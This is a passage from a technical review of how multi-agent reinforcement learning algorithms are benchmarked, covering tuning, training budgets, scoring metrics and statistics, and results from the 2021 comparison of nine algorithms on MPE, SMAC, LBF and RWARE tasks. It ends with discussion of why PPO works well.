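Every algorithm has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate or the size of the network. Papoudakis and colleagues searched a grid of settings separately for each algorithm in each environment. To save time, they searched on only one task per environment: Speaker-Listener in MPE, *3s5z* in SMAC, *15x15-3p-5f* in LBF and Tiny 4p in RWARE. They trained each combination of settings with three seeds and used the best one for every task in that environment.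 Settings that work best for four robots may not work best for two, so this method slightly favours algorithms whose settings transfer well between tasks.

Papadopoulos and colleagues did no extensive hyperparameter search. They ran QMIX, MAA2C, MAPPO and COMA with EPyMARL's default settings, and seven newer algorithms with the settings their inventors had suggested for hard tasks. They justify this with preliminary results that showed no significant differences. Still, many of the suggested settings come from StarCraft or football, so a low score on a warehouse task may be partly due to the settings.

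Gorsane and colleagues want researchers to tune all baselines with the same computing budget. This is fairer than tuning only the new method, though a slow algorithm then gets fewer trials than a fast one.

The search must also stay separate from the final scoring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Atari video games, a common benchmark for single agents. The published results for an algorithm called SUNRISE used the best of eight settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues scored an older rival the same way, using a dummy setting that changed nothing, and found that this scoring method alone accounted for much of SUNRISE's advantage.

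### The training budget

The largest disagreement is over how many steps each algorithm should get. Papoudakis and colleagues gave on-policy methods ten times as many as off-policy ones: 20 million against 2 million in MPE and LBF, and 40 million against 4 million in SMAC and RWARE. They argued that on-policy methods learn less from each step but do less computation per step, so they can take many more steps in a similar time if the simulator is reasonably fast. Gorsane and colleagues adopted the same ratio, with defaults of 20 million steps for on-policy methods and 2 million for off-policy ones.

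Papadopoulos and colleagues gave every algorithm the same number of steps: 10 million in MPE and LBF, 40 million in RWARE, and between 5 and 100 million elsewhere. They also published the training times, which let readers check the running-time argument. The table shows average hours per environment for one off-policy method, QMIX, and two on-policy ones.

| Environment | QMIX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
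| LBF | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| RWARE | 46 | 9 | 12 |
| MPE (Spread) | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Overcooked | 86 | 19 | 28 |
| Pressure Plate | 22 | 4 | 7 |
| PettingZoo (images) | 40 | 95 | 82 |

In the first five rows, QMIX takes three to eight times as long as the on-policy methods for the same number of steps. If time grows in proportion to steps, on-policy runs with ten times as many steps would take about 1.3 to 3.3 times as long as QMIX's. Running time therefore justifies giving on-policy methods about three to eight times as many steps in these environments, rather than ten. It doesn't justify any extra steps on the image tasks, where MAPPO would take about 20 times as long as QMIX if it had ten times as many steps.

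The case for equal steps is strongest when steps are hard to collect, as they are with a slow simulator or real robots. Sparse rewards are another reason, because a team that trains for ten times as long has ten times as many chances to make its first delivery by luck. A high score in RWARE could therefore come from longer training. The 2025 results suggest that training length doesn't fully explain the scores, because QMIX had as many steps as MAPPO in the three hard warehouse tasks and still delivered almost nothing.

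Many users care about wall-clock time, the real time a run takes, but it depends on the hardware and code as well as the algorithm. Papadopoulos and colleagues, for example, attribute the reversal on image tasks to parallel simulation, which usually speeds up on-policy training but worked badly with an image-recognition network that needed a graphics processor. No single budget is fair for every purpose, but a study that plots return against steps and also reports training time and hardware lets readers apply the budget that fits their needs.

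### Seeds and evaluation episodes

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same task can produce very different results, because the initial network weights, the exploration and the task all involve chance. Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten independent runs per task, but both large comparisons used five. The main obstacle to doing more runs is computing time. The final experiments of Papoudakis and colleagues took 138,916 processor hours, excluding the hyperparameter search.

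The recommendation of ten comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller samples from these runs to see what a study with fewer runs would have reported. Researchers often summarise results by the median score across games, and estimating that median precisely took 50 to 100 runs. Even with 100 runs in each batch, two batches of the same algorithm could differ by 20%. With better statistics and all 26 games pooled, about ten runs gave trustworthy confidence intervals, while three gave intervals that were too narrow. An interval for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs.

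Multi-agent suites are much smaller than the Atari set. Ten runs per task give only 30 scores to pool across the three RWARE tasks, compared with 260 for Atari, so ten is a minimum here and may well be too few. Using the same fixed seeds for every algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because it doesn't show how an algorithm would do with other seeds, and some GPU computations vary even when the seed is the same.

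During a run, researchers regularly pause training, switch off random exploration and let the current policies play test episodes. Under the 2022 protocol, they run 32 episodes every 10,000 steps. These take only 800 steps in MPE, but 16,000 in RWARE, where episodes last 500 steps, so testing would take more steps than training. Papoudakis and colleagues avoided this by testing only 41 times per run outside the matrix games, with 100 episodes each time. Gorsane and colleagues accept that such numbers depend on the environment.

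### One score per run

A training run produces a curve of test results, which a comparison usually reduces to one number. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, proposed the absolute metric, which is the average return, over 100 evaluation episodes, of the best policy found at any point in training. They objected to using the result at the end of training because learning is often unstable, so the last policies may be worse than an earlier one that a user would have saved.

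Gorsane and colleagues adopted this metric with 320 episodes, ten times the usual number. The fresh test matters because the highest of many noisy results is usually too high. Suppose a policy has a true average return of 10 and never changes, and each test misses this value by about 1 in either direction. The highest of 200 tests will then be around 12.7 on average. Testing the chosen policy again brings the estimate back to about 10. Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of inflation in published work. The reported score for an algorithm called CURL was the highest of ten tests during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older method the same way, its result was far above CURL's.

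The absolute metric still hides instability, since a run that reaches a high return and then collapses is scored only on its best policy. It also favors methods with larger training budgets. If both kinds of method are tested every 10,000 steps, an on-policy run has 2,000 policies to choose from and an off-policy run has only 200. Testing the chosen policy again corrects for lucky episodes in the first test, but the on-policy run still benefits from having more policies to choose from.

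The two large comparisons used other definitions of "best". Papoudakis and colleagues averaged all five seeds at each point in training and reported the highest average. They also reported the average over all of training, which is higher when an algorithm learns quickly. Papadopoulos and colleagues took the best policy from the last part of each run.

| Choice | Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021 | Gorsane and colleagues, 2022 protocol | Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2025 |
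|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Grid search on one task per environment | Same computing budget for all baselines | Default or published settings |
| Steps, off-policy | 2 or 4 million (fewer in matrix games) | 2 million | 5 to 100 million |
| Steps, on-policy | Ten times as many | 20 million | Same as off-policy |
| Runs per task | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Test episodes | 100, at 41 points (100 points in matrix games) | 32, every 10,000 steps | 100, every 50,000 steps |
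| Main score | Highest average over the seeds | Best policy of each run, tested again on 320 episodes | Best policy late in each run |
| Confidence interval | 95% | 95% | 75% |

### Putting tasks on one scale

Returns on different tasks have different units. A perfect LBF return is 1, a good RWARE return may be 30, and returns in Spread are negative. Before averaging over tasks, both Papoudakis and colleagues and the 2022 protocol apply min-max normalisation. If $G_t^a$ is the return of algorithm $a$ on task $t$, and the minimum and maximum run over all the algorithms in the study, the normalised score is

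$$x_t^a = \frac{G_t^a - \min(G_t)}{\max(G_t) - \min(G_t)}.$$

In the 2021 study, the highest return on RWARE's Tiny 4p task was MAPPO's 49.42 and the lowest was QMIX's 0.30. IPPO scored 31.82, so its normalised score is $(31.82 - 0.30)/(49.42 - 0.30) = 0.64$. Without MAPPO, the highest return would have been MAA2C's 32.50, and IPPO's normalised score would have been $(31.82 - 0.30)/(32.50 - 0.30) = 0.98$.

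| Algorithm | Return | Normalised, all nine algorithms | Normalised, without MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 49.42 | 1.00 | – |
| MAA2C | 32.50 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| IPPO | 31.82 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| IA2C | 26.34 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| QMIX | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

IPPO delivers the same number of shelves in both cases. A normalised score thus depends on which other algorithms are in the comparison, so readers can't compare it across papers. The method also exaggerates small differences. If every algorithm collects between 98% and 100% of the food in an LBF task, the worst gets 0 and the best 1, and the task counts as much in the average as a task where their scores differ widely. Fixed reference points avoid both problems. Atari researchers often set 0 at the score of a random player and 1 at that of an average human. LBF returns and win rates already run from 0 to 1 and need no rescaling.

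### Combining the scores

Each algorithm now has a table of normalised scores from $N$ runs on each of $M$ tasks. Agarwal and colleagues recommend several ways to summarise this table, and Gorsane and colleagues include them all.

The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of the scores. With all $K = MN$ scores in order from $x_{(1)}$, the lowest, to $x_{(K)}$, and $K$ divisible by four,

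$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{K} \sum_{k=K/4+1}^{3K/4} x_{(k)}.$$

For the eight scores 0, 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1 and 1, the interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest two and the highest two and averages the rest, which gives 0.65, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.575. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the IQM because a few extreme scores can dominate a mean, while a median barely changes if an algorithm fails on almost half the tasks.

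Min-max scores can't go above 1, so extreme values are a smaller danger here than on Atari, where some algorithms score over 50 times the human level on a single game. The IQM can also hide a failure. An algorithm that scores 1 in every run on three tasks and 0 in every run on a fourth has an IQM of 1, since the zeros are exactly the quarter that the formula discards. That is a serious weakness when the purpose is to find out which algorithms do well across different kinds of task. The optimality gap makes up for it. It measures how far the scores fall short of a target $\gamma$, usually 1:

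$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(\gamma - x_{(k)},\, 0).$$

In this example the gap is 0.25, and a lower gap is better.

To show how much the IQM could change by chance, the protocol adds a stratified bootstrap interval. A program draws $N$ runs at random from the $N$ actual runs on each task, so some runs appear twice and others not at all. It computes the IQM of this new table and repeats the process thousands of times. The 95% interval is

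$$\left[\theta^*_{2.5\%},\; \theta^*_{97.5\%}\right],$$

where $\theta^*_{p}$ is the value that a share $p$ of these recomputed IQMs fall below. "Stratified" means that the program draws separately within each task, so every task keeps its weight. If researchers could repeat the whole study many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true value. The interval reflects the luck of the runs but not the choice of tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the Atari games as well, the intervals became much wider.

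The probability of improvement answers a simpler question: how likely is algorithm $X$ to beat algorithm $Y$ on a randomly chosen task? On each task, it compares every run of $X$ with every run of $Y$ and counts a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. With $S$ for this count and $N$ runs of each algorithm, the average over tasks is

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} S(x_{m,i},\, y_{m,j}).$$

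If $X$ scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 on a task and $Y$ scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, then $X$ wins six of the nine pairs and ties one, which gives 6.5/9, or 0.72. A value of 0.5 means neither has an advantage. The measure ignores the size of each win, so a tiny but consistent improvement can score 1. But it depends only on the order of the two algorithms' scores within a task, so adding or removing a third algorithm can't change it.

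A performance profile shows the whole distribution. For each threshold $\tau$, it plots the share of runs that score above it:

$$\text{profile}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of the } K \text{ scores above } \tau}{K}.$$

If an algorithm's curve starts at 0.75 and stays flat until the right-hand edge, the algorithm fails completely in a quarter of its runs and does perfectly in the rest. An algorithm whose curve lies above another's everywhere is better at every level of performance. With many tasks the curves usually cross, and the reader can see whether an algorithm is better at avoiding failures or at reaching high scores.

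Gorsane and colleagues tested their protocol on Flatland, a simulator of trains on a rail network, with five trains and ten runs per algorithm. QMIX had an interquartile mean (IQM) of 0.59 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.95), VDN 0.58 (0.13 to 0.95) and IQL 0.31 (0.00 to 0.80). They drew no firm conclusion about which algorithm was best. With only one task, they could not pool results across tasks, and ten runs were too few to rank the algorithms reliably.

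Overlapping intervals don't show that two algorithms are equally good, and Agarwal and colleagues advise computing an interval for the difference instead. Likewise, a non-significant test doesn't show that two algorithms are equal. Papoudakis and colleagues put an asterisk next to every algorithm that a t-test could not separate from the best one. In Tag, MAA2C has an asterisk despite a return of 19.95 against QMIX's 31.18, because its results varied so widely across only five seeds. The margins in the 2025 tables also need careful reading, because they are 75% intervals, which with five seeds are only about half as wide as 95% intervals.

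### Shared code

Small programming decisions, such as whether to rescale rewards, can change a result as much as the choice of algorithm. Shared libraries reduce this problem by running all the algorithms on common code. EPyMARL extends an earlier library, PyMARL, with five policy-gradient methods, and lets users switch parameter sharing, reward rescaling and recurrent networks on or off. PyMARLzoo+, from Papadopoulos and colleagues, adds newer algorithms and 59 tasks, 49 of them from PettingZoo. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) introduced a separate library built on TorchRL, a maintained collection of reinforcement learning components. It standardises configuration and reporting, and lets users start a whole benchmark with one line. Gorsane and colleagues ran their Flatland trial in another library, Mava. JaxMARL and later versions of Mava use JAX to run the simulator and the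 learning together on a graphics processor, which makes it much more practical to run ten or more seeds.

Researchers who use these libraries still have to decide which tasks to include, how long to train and how carefully to tune. The libraries' default settings can become an unplanned standard, as EPyMARL's did for four of the algorithms in the 2025 comparison. Common code also hasn't made results agree between papers. In *How much can change in a year?*, Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023) found that reported scores for QMIX on the same StarCraft scenarios still varied widely.

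## What did the 2021 comparison of nine algorithms on 25 tasks find?

Papoudakis and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had compared recent multi-agent algorithms on a common set of tasks. They trained each of the nine algorithms ten times on every task, five times with one network shared by all agents and five times with a separate network for each agent. The 2,250 runs took about 139,000 processor hours, which coauthor Schäfer (2024) converts to almost 16 years in *Efficient Exploration in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

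The group tuned hyperparameters on one task per environment, and Schäfer adds that it ran one search for shared networks and another for separate ones. Most results below are maximum returns, meaning the highest average return over the five seeds at any test point. On each task, the group used t-tests at the 5% level to compare the best algorithm with each of the others.

The table gives maximum returns with shared networks on 14 of the 25 tasks. Higher is better, including where returns are negative, and bold marks the best result.

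| Task | IQL | IA2C | IPPO | MADDPG | COMA | MAA2C | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | **195** | 175 | 175 | 170 | 185 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Penalty game, $k=-25$ | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| MPE Speaker-Listener | −18.36 | −12.60 | −13.10 | −13.56 | −30.40 | −10.71 | **−10.68** | −15.95 | −11.56 |
| MPE Adversary | 9.38 | 12.12 | **12.17** | 8.97 | 8.05 | 12.06 | 11.30 | 9.28 | 9.67 |
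| MPE Tag | 22.18 | 17.44 | 19.44 | 12.50 | 8.72 | 19.95 | 18.52 | 24.50 | **31.18** |
| SMAC *corridor* | 15.72 | **18.59** | 17.97 | 5.85 | 7.75 | 8.97 | 17.14 | 15.25 | 16.45 |
| SMAC *MMM2* | 13.69 | 10.70 | 11.37 | 3.96 | 6.95 | 10.37 | 17.78 | **18.49** | 18.40 |
| SMAC *3s_vs_5z* | **21.15** | 4.42 | 19.36 | 5.99 | 3.23 | 6.68 | 18.17 | 19.03 | 16.04 |
| LBF *10x10-3p-3f-2s* | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.29 | **0.96** | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
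| LBF *15x15-4p-3f* | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.17 | **1.00** | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| LBF *15x15-4p-5f* | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.12 | **0.95** | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| RWARE Tiny 2p | 0.28 | 8.18 | 20.22 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 8.38 | **21.16** | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| RWARE Tiny 4p | 0.72 | 26.34 | 31.82 | 0.54 | 1.16 | 32.50 | **49.42** | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| RWARE Small 4p | 0.14 | 6.54 | 19.78 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 10.30 | **27.00** | 0.18 | 0.06 |

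### Results by environment

In the penalty game with a negative $k$, every algorithm settled at or just below 50 out of a possible 250, the return for playing the safe action B in every round. With $k=0$, which removes the penalty for a mismatch, all nine reached 250 or came within 0.02 of it. Most also took the safe option in the climbing game, worth 175 out of 275. IQL averaged 195, but the spread of its results is consistent with two runs that found the best pair of actions and three that earned 175 or less. Pareto Actor-Critic, released by the same research group in 2023, is meant to keep agents from settling for the safe option. Each agent assumes that its teammates will choose the actions that lead to the best joint outcome. EPyMARL's developers report in its guide, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, that the algorithm does very well on these matrix games.

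QMIX has its clearest win in MPE's Tag task, with a maximum return of 31.18 against 24.50 for VDN and 18.52 for MAPPO. It also has the highest maximum return in Spread. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute its lead over VDN to the mixing network, because rewards in MPE depend on complicated interactions between agents that a sum of individual values doesn't capture well. But QMIX learned slowly. Its return in Tag averaged over all of training is 15.00, close to VDN's 15.24 and not far above MAPPO's 13.78.

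Actor-critic methods did better on the other two MPE tasks. In Adversary, IPPO, IA2C and MAA2C all reached about 12, while QMIX reached 9.67. In Speaker-Listener, the poor but safe solution that learners often settle on earns about −17. IQL (−18.36) and VDN (−15.95) averaged close to this, so many of their runs probably never learned to communicate usefully. MAPPO and MAA2C both reached about −10.7.

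No family of algorithms was best across the StarCraft tasks. On *MMM2*, the task with the largest team, VDN, QMIX and MAPPO had similar returns (18.49, 18.40 and 17.78), but VDN and QMIX each won 89% of their battles while MAPPO won 73%. On *3s_vs_5z*, IQL had the highest return but won only 67% of its battles, while IPPO won 72% with a lower return. The 95% interval around IPPO's win rate extends 43 percentage points either way, so neither ranking is certain. IA2C had the highest return on *corridor* but never won a battle on *3s_vs_5z*.

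Most algorithms collected nearly all the food on the small LBF grids, but their results differed widely on the 15-by-15 grids. In *15x15-4p-3f*, MAA2C collected all the food and the other A2C and PPO methods at least 96%, while VDN collected 38% and QMIX 15%. IA2C did almost as well as MAA2C in LBF despite having no central critic. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that independent agents do well in LBF because walking to the nearest food and trying to load it is a good policy, especially when teammates do the same.

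The PPO methods do worse than the A2C methods when agents see only two squares in each direction. On *10x10-3p-3f-2s*, IPPO and MAPPO score 0.70 and 0.72, while IA2C and MAA2C score 0.94 and 0.96. The tuning may be partly responsible. The group tuned on a task in which agents see the whole grid, and the search selected feed-forward policies for both PPO methods and recurrent ones for both A2C methods. Feed-forward policies have no memory, which is a disadvantage when food goes out of sight. But IPPO with separate networks had a recurrent policy and still scored only 0.72, so the lack of memory can't be the whole explanation.

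The gaps between algorithms were widest on RWARE. On Tiny 4p, MAPPO's four robots together delivered 49.42 shelves per episode, or about one every ten steps. They also learned quickly, averaging 40.17 shelves per episode over all of training, compared with 14.39 for MAA2C. VDN and QMIX delivered less than one shelf per episode on all three RWARE tasks. Papoudakis and colleagues suspect that value decomposition needs more frequent rewards to learn useful individual values.

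On Tiny 2p and Small 4p, IPPO delivered about twice as many shelves as MAA2C, so switching from A2C to PPO made more difference there than adding a central critic. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the gain to PPO's clipped objective, which let the PPO methods make four passes over each batch. But in RWARE, the PPO methods also used networks twice as wide as those of the A2C methods and estimated returns over ten steps instead of five.

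### What a central critic adds

IA2C and MAA2C differ only in their critic, as do IPPO and MAPPO. Outside the matrix games, MAA2C equals or beats IA2C on 14 of the 19 tasks, and MAPPO equals or beats IPPO on 14. Many of the differences are tiny, and MAA2C and MAPPO mostly fall short on different tasks.

A central critic should help most when each agent sees little, and the RWARE results mostly fit this. On Small 4p, the central critic raised deliveries from 6.54 to 10.30 for A2C and from 19.78 to 27.00 for PPO. On Tiny 2p, it made almost no difference. Papoudakis and colleagues attribute this difference to the narrow corridors, where two robots rarely get stuck but four have to coordinate to keep moving. In tasks where every agent sees everything, the local and central critics have the same information and score similarly. On *15x15-4p-5f*, for example, IA2C scores 0.93 and MAA2C 0.95.

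These comparisons are only as clean as the settings behind them. According to the settings that Papoudakis and colleagues list in their appendix, IA2C and MAA2C used identical ones in SMAC and RWARE when agents shared a network. IPPO and MAPPO did not. In RWARE, the search gave IPPO a recurrent policy and MAPPO a feed-forward one, so their difference may not come from the critic alone. With separate networks, the search happened to choose identical settings for IPPO and MAPPO in RWARE, which makes those runs the better test:

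| RWARE task | IPPO, shared | MAPPO, shared | IPPO, separate | MAPPO, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny 2p | 20.22 | 21.16 | 8.70 | 17.48 |
| Tiny 4p | 31.82 | 49.42 | 14.10 | 38.74 |
| Small 4p | 19.78 | 27.00 | 5.78 | 13.78 |

With separate networks, MAPPO delivers at least twice as many shelves as IPPO on all three tasks, including the one with only two robots. This is stronger evidence that the central critic helps than the shared-network results are, but it also casts doubt on the explanation that a central critic adds little when there are only two robots.

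A central critic helped on some SMAC tasks and hurt on others. MAPPO did much better than IPPO on *3s5z* (20.39 against 13.36) and *MMM2* (17.78 against 11.37). But on *corridor*, IA2C won 80% of its battles and MAA2C won none with the same settings. Papoudakis and colleagues note that MAA2C is weak on a couple of SMAC tasks but don't explain why.

### Why COMA and MADDPG did badly

COMA has some of the lowest returns in most environments and is competitive only on SMAC's *3s5z*. In Speaker-Listener its return is −30.40, far below what a listener could earn by staying near the middle of the landmarks. Papoudakis and colleagues found that COMA's counterfactual advantage varied greatly from sample to sample. This makes the learning signal noisy, so a good action may often get a negative score. COMA is on-policy and had the larger budget of 20 or 40 million steps, so short training doesn't explain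 its low returns.

Sharing a network seems to have made COMA worse. With separate networks, its return rose from 0.61 to 0.95 on *8x8-2p-2f-c*, from 0.45 to 0.92 on the version with limited sight, and from 8.72 to 19.14 in Tag. It still failed on the large LBF grids and in RWARE.

Papoudakis and colleagues blame MADDPG's low scores in LBF and RWARE on the Gumbel-Softmax method, the smooth approximation that it uses for discrete actions. With action scores $z$ and random noise $g$, the approximation is

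$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z+g}{\tau}\right).$$

A low temperature $\tau$ keeps the result close to a real choice but can make the gradients extreme, while a high temperature gives smooth gradients that are biased, meaning wrong on average. In *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in MADDPG*, Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) tested this explanation on nine of the same tasks, seven in LBF and two in RWARE. They kept most of MADDPG's 2021 settings, including a temperature of 1, and compared the original method with four alternatives.

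The best alternative, called Gapped Straight-Through, replaces the noise with two fixed adjustments. It first samples an action and raises that action's score to match the highest one. It then lowers any other score that is less than 1 below that value until it is exactly 1 below. For example, if the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the second action is sampled, they become 1, 2 and 0. The gradient then comes from the softmax of the adjusted scores.

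This method raised MADDPG's return from 2.68 to 4.16 on the tiny warehouse with four robots, a gain of 55%, and from 0.33 to 0.48 on *15x15-4p-5f*. It made no significant difference on the two 8-by-8 LBF grids. Lowering the temperature alone raised the return on *15x15-4p-5f* to 0.46, which supports the idea that bias was a problem. Tilbury and colleagues conclude that it was, and Schäfer regards the 2021 explanation as confirmed.

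The effect is too small to explain most of MADDPG's deficit, however. A return of 4.16 is still less than a tenth of MAPPO's 49.42. The original method also did far better in the 2023 experiments than in 2021:

| LBF task | 2021, original method | 2023, original method | 2023, Gapped Straight-Through |
|---|---|---|---|
| *10x10-3p-3f* | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| *15x15-3p-5f* | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
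| *15x15-4p-3f* | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| *15x15-4p-5f* | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Tilbury and colleagues trained for 6 to 7.5 million steps on these four tasks, compared with 2 million in 2021. They did not intend their results to be compared with the earlier ones, and the experiments may differ in other ways. Still, longer training is the most likely cause of the jump, which is larger on all four tasks than the gain from the better gradient method.

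### Shared and separate networks

Averaged over the nine algorithms, sharing a network raised normalised returns in every environment except the matrix games. Papoudakis and colleagues caution that these averages don't seem to differ significantly, but some individual differences are very large. On *MMM2*, MAPPO won 73% of its battles with a shared network and none with separate ones. On *3s_vs_5z*, IPPO's win rate fell from 72% to zero and IQL's from 67% to zero.

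Papoudakis and colleagues expected parameter sharing to help most when rewards are sparse, as they are on larger maps or with fewer agents, because a shared network trains on more data for the same number of steps. The RWARE results support this for map size. With four robots, MAPPO made 22% fewer deliveries on the Tiny map when it used separate networks instead of a shared one, and 49% fewer on the larger Small map. The results don't support it for team size, because the drop on the Tiny map was slightly smaller with two robots (17%) than with four.

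Separate networks helped in the penalty game with $k=-25$. MAA2C's average rose from 50 to 130, which corresponds to two of its five runs finding the best outcome of 250. IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG each averaged about 90, or one successful run in five. The best outcome requires the two agents to choose different actions. A shared network receives the same observation for both agents, and only their identity labels differ, which may make that outcome harder to find. None of the policy-gradient methods found it at $k=-50$ or below, even with separate networks.

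The rankings also depend on whether agents share a network. On *corridor*, IA2C has the highest return with shared networks and QMIX with separate ones. For separate networks in LBF, Papoudakis and colleagues list a maximum return of 0.22 for QMIX on *10x10-3p-3f* but an average over training of 0.81, which is impossible because an average can't exceed the maximum. IQL and VDN have the same problem on that task, and Schäfer repeats the figures in his thesis. The maximums, the averages or both must be wrong, so these results can't be used to measure how much the value-based methods gain from sharing a network in LBF.

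### How well did value decomposition do?

The results give only weak support to the summary by Papoudakis and colleagues, which says that VDN and QMIX do at least as well as every other algorithm on most tasks outside RWARE. VDN or QMIX is best, or not significantly different from the best, on 13 of those 22 tasks, but five of the 13 are penalty games, in which almost every algorithm tied. Without the penalty games, the count is 8 of 17 for VDN or QMIX and 15 of 17 for MAA2C or MAPPO.

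The table below counts the tasks on which each algorithm was best or not significantly different from the best, leaving out the matrix games.

| Algorithm | MPE (4 tasks) | SMAC (5) | LBF (7) | RWARE (3) | Total (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| IA2C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| IPPO | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| MADDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| COMA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MAA2C | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
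| MAPPO | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| VDN | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| QMIX | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

These totals are a rough guide. They favour algorithms with erratic results, because a t-test is less likely to find a significant difference when the runs vary widely. In Speaker-Listener, for example, IA2C counts as level with the best and QMIX does not, although QMIX has the higher average. The totals also depend on the number of tasks in each environment. LBF supplies more than a third of the 19 tasks, and more than half of the successes of IA2C and MAA2C. MAPPO comes third by this count, but only MAPPO and IPPO are best or level with the best on at least one task in every environment.

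Value decomposition does well in SMAC, where VDN or QMIX is among the best algorithms on four of five tasks. It does worse than the best actor-critic method on the three 15-by-15 LBF grids, where the better of VDN and QMIX scores 0.15, 0.38 and 0.30, compared with 0.89, 1.00 and 0.95.

The training budget may explain much of this gap. All four off-policy methods (IQL, MADDPG, VDN and QMIX) did badly on the large grids, and they trained for 2 million steps instead of 20 million. All the on-policy methods except COMA did well. IQL beat QMIX on two of the three grids, so the difficulty isn't specific to value decomposition. In the longer runs of 2023, MADDPG rose from 0.17 to 0.79 on *15x15-4p-3f*, which suggests that VDN and QMIX could also have improved with more steps.

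Schäfer defends the unequal budgets on the grounds that both groups made the same number of updates. The off-policy methods collected data from one copy of the environment and updated after each episode, while the on-policy methods collected data from ten copies before each update and so needed ten times as many steps. This is a reasonable way to equalise learning effort, but it gives the off-policy methods a tenth of the chances to find a rare reward. Schäfer also counts PPO's four passes over a batch as a single update.

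The comparison tested small teams, with at most four agents in LBF and RWARE and ten in *MMM2*. All the tasks are cooperative, and the opponents in Adversary, Tag and SMAC don't learn. Papoudakis and colleagues left competitive tasks, communication and methods designed to improve exploration to future work.

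## Why does PPO do so well, and does a centralised critic help it?

Around 2020, few researchers expected PPO to do well on cooperative multi-agent tasks. Work on single agents had convinced many that methods with a replay buffer need far fewer samples than on-policy methods like PPO. On-policy learning had produced famous results such as OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, but projects on that scale took tens of thousands of processor cores. Yu and colleagues suggest that academic groups neglected PPO partly for this reason and partly because settings that work for a single agent often fail for a team.

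Independent PPO faced a further objection, which is that an agent can't learn reliably while its teammates keep changing. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example. Three agents each receive a noisy reading of the same unknown number. Each multiplies its reading by a factor $K_i$ and reports the result, and the team's score depends on how close the average report is to the true number. With the noise levels in the example, agent 1's best factor is

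$$K_1 = 2 - \tfrac{2}{3}(K_2 + K_3),$$

and the same holds for the other two agents. The best choice for the team is about 0.86 for everyone. Suppose all three start at 0 and repeatedly switch to their best factor at the same moment. They go to 2, then −0.67, 2.89 and −1.85, and the swings keep growing, because all three correct the same error at once. If they take turns, they converge. They also converge if all three move at once but only halfway to their best factor each time, which gives 1, 0.83 and 0.86. Small, cautious updates can therefore make simultaneous learning stable, and PPO's clipping is a way of making updates cautious.

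### Independent PPO in StarCraft

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained IPPO on 16 SMAC maps in 2020, with light tuning for individual maps. It clearly beat QMIX on three of the hardest, *corridor*, *3s5z_vs_3s6z* and *6h_vs_8z*, and generally did better than IQL. They also compared it with MAPPO, using figures from an anonymous draft of September 2020. After 10 million steps, IPPO won 80% of its battles on *corridor*, where MAPPO won none, and 60% on *6h_vs_8z*, where MAPPO won 9%. Giving IPPO's critics the full state made its results on hard maps substantially worse.

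They removed parts of IPPO to find out what made it work. Without any clipping, IPPO becomes a form of independent actor-critic, and it did poorly on all six maps they tried. Clipping the policy's changes was essential, while clipping the critic's changes helped only on some maps, such as *corridor* and *MMM2*. The unclipped version didn't catch up when they lowered its learning rate, which suggests that clipping does more than slow learning down. They suggest that it blocks the occasional disastrous update and so protects agents from their teammates' changes. This is plausible, but they measured win rates, not how much the teammates' behaviour changed.

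They also suggest that SMAC is easier for independent learners than matrix games are. A battle lasts many steps, so agents can often reach a good joint plan through small adjustments instead of all having to switch at once. IPPO still failed on Stag Hunt, a game that penalises an agent for trying to catch a stag alone.

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, tried to put the argument about clipping on a mathematical footing. The usual guarantee for this type of method is that a small enough policy change won't reduce the return. It assumes that the environment stays fixed, which isn't true when teammates learn too. They derived a replacement for $N$ agents:

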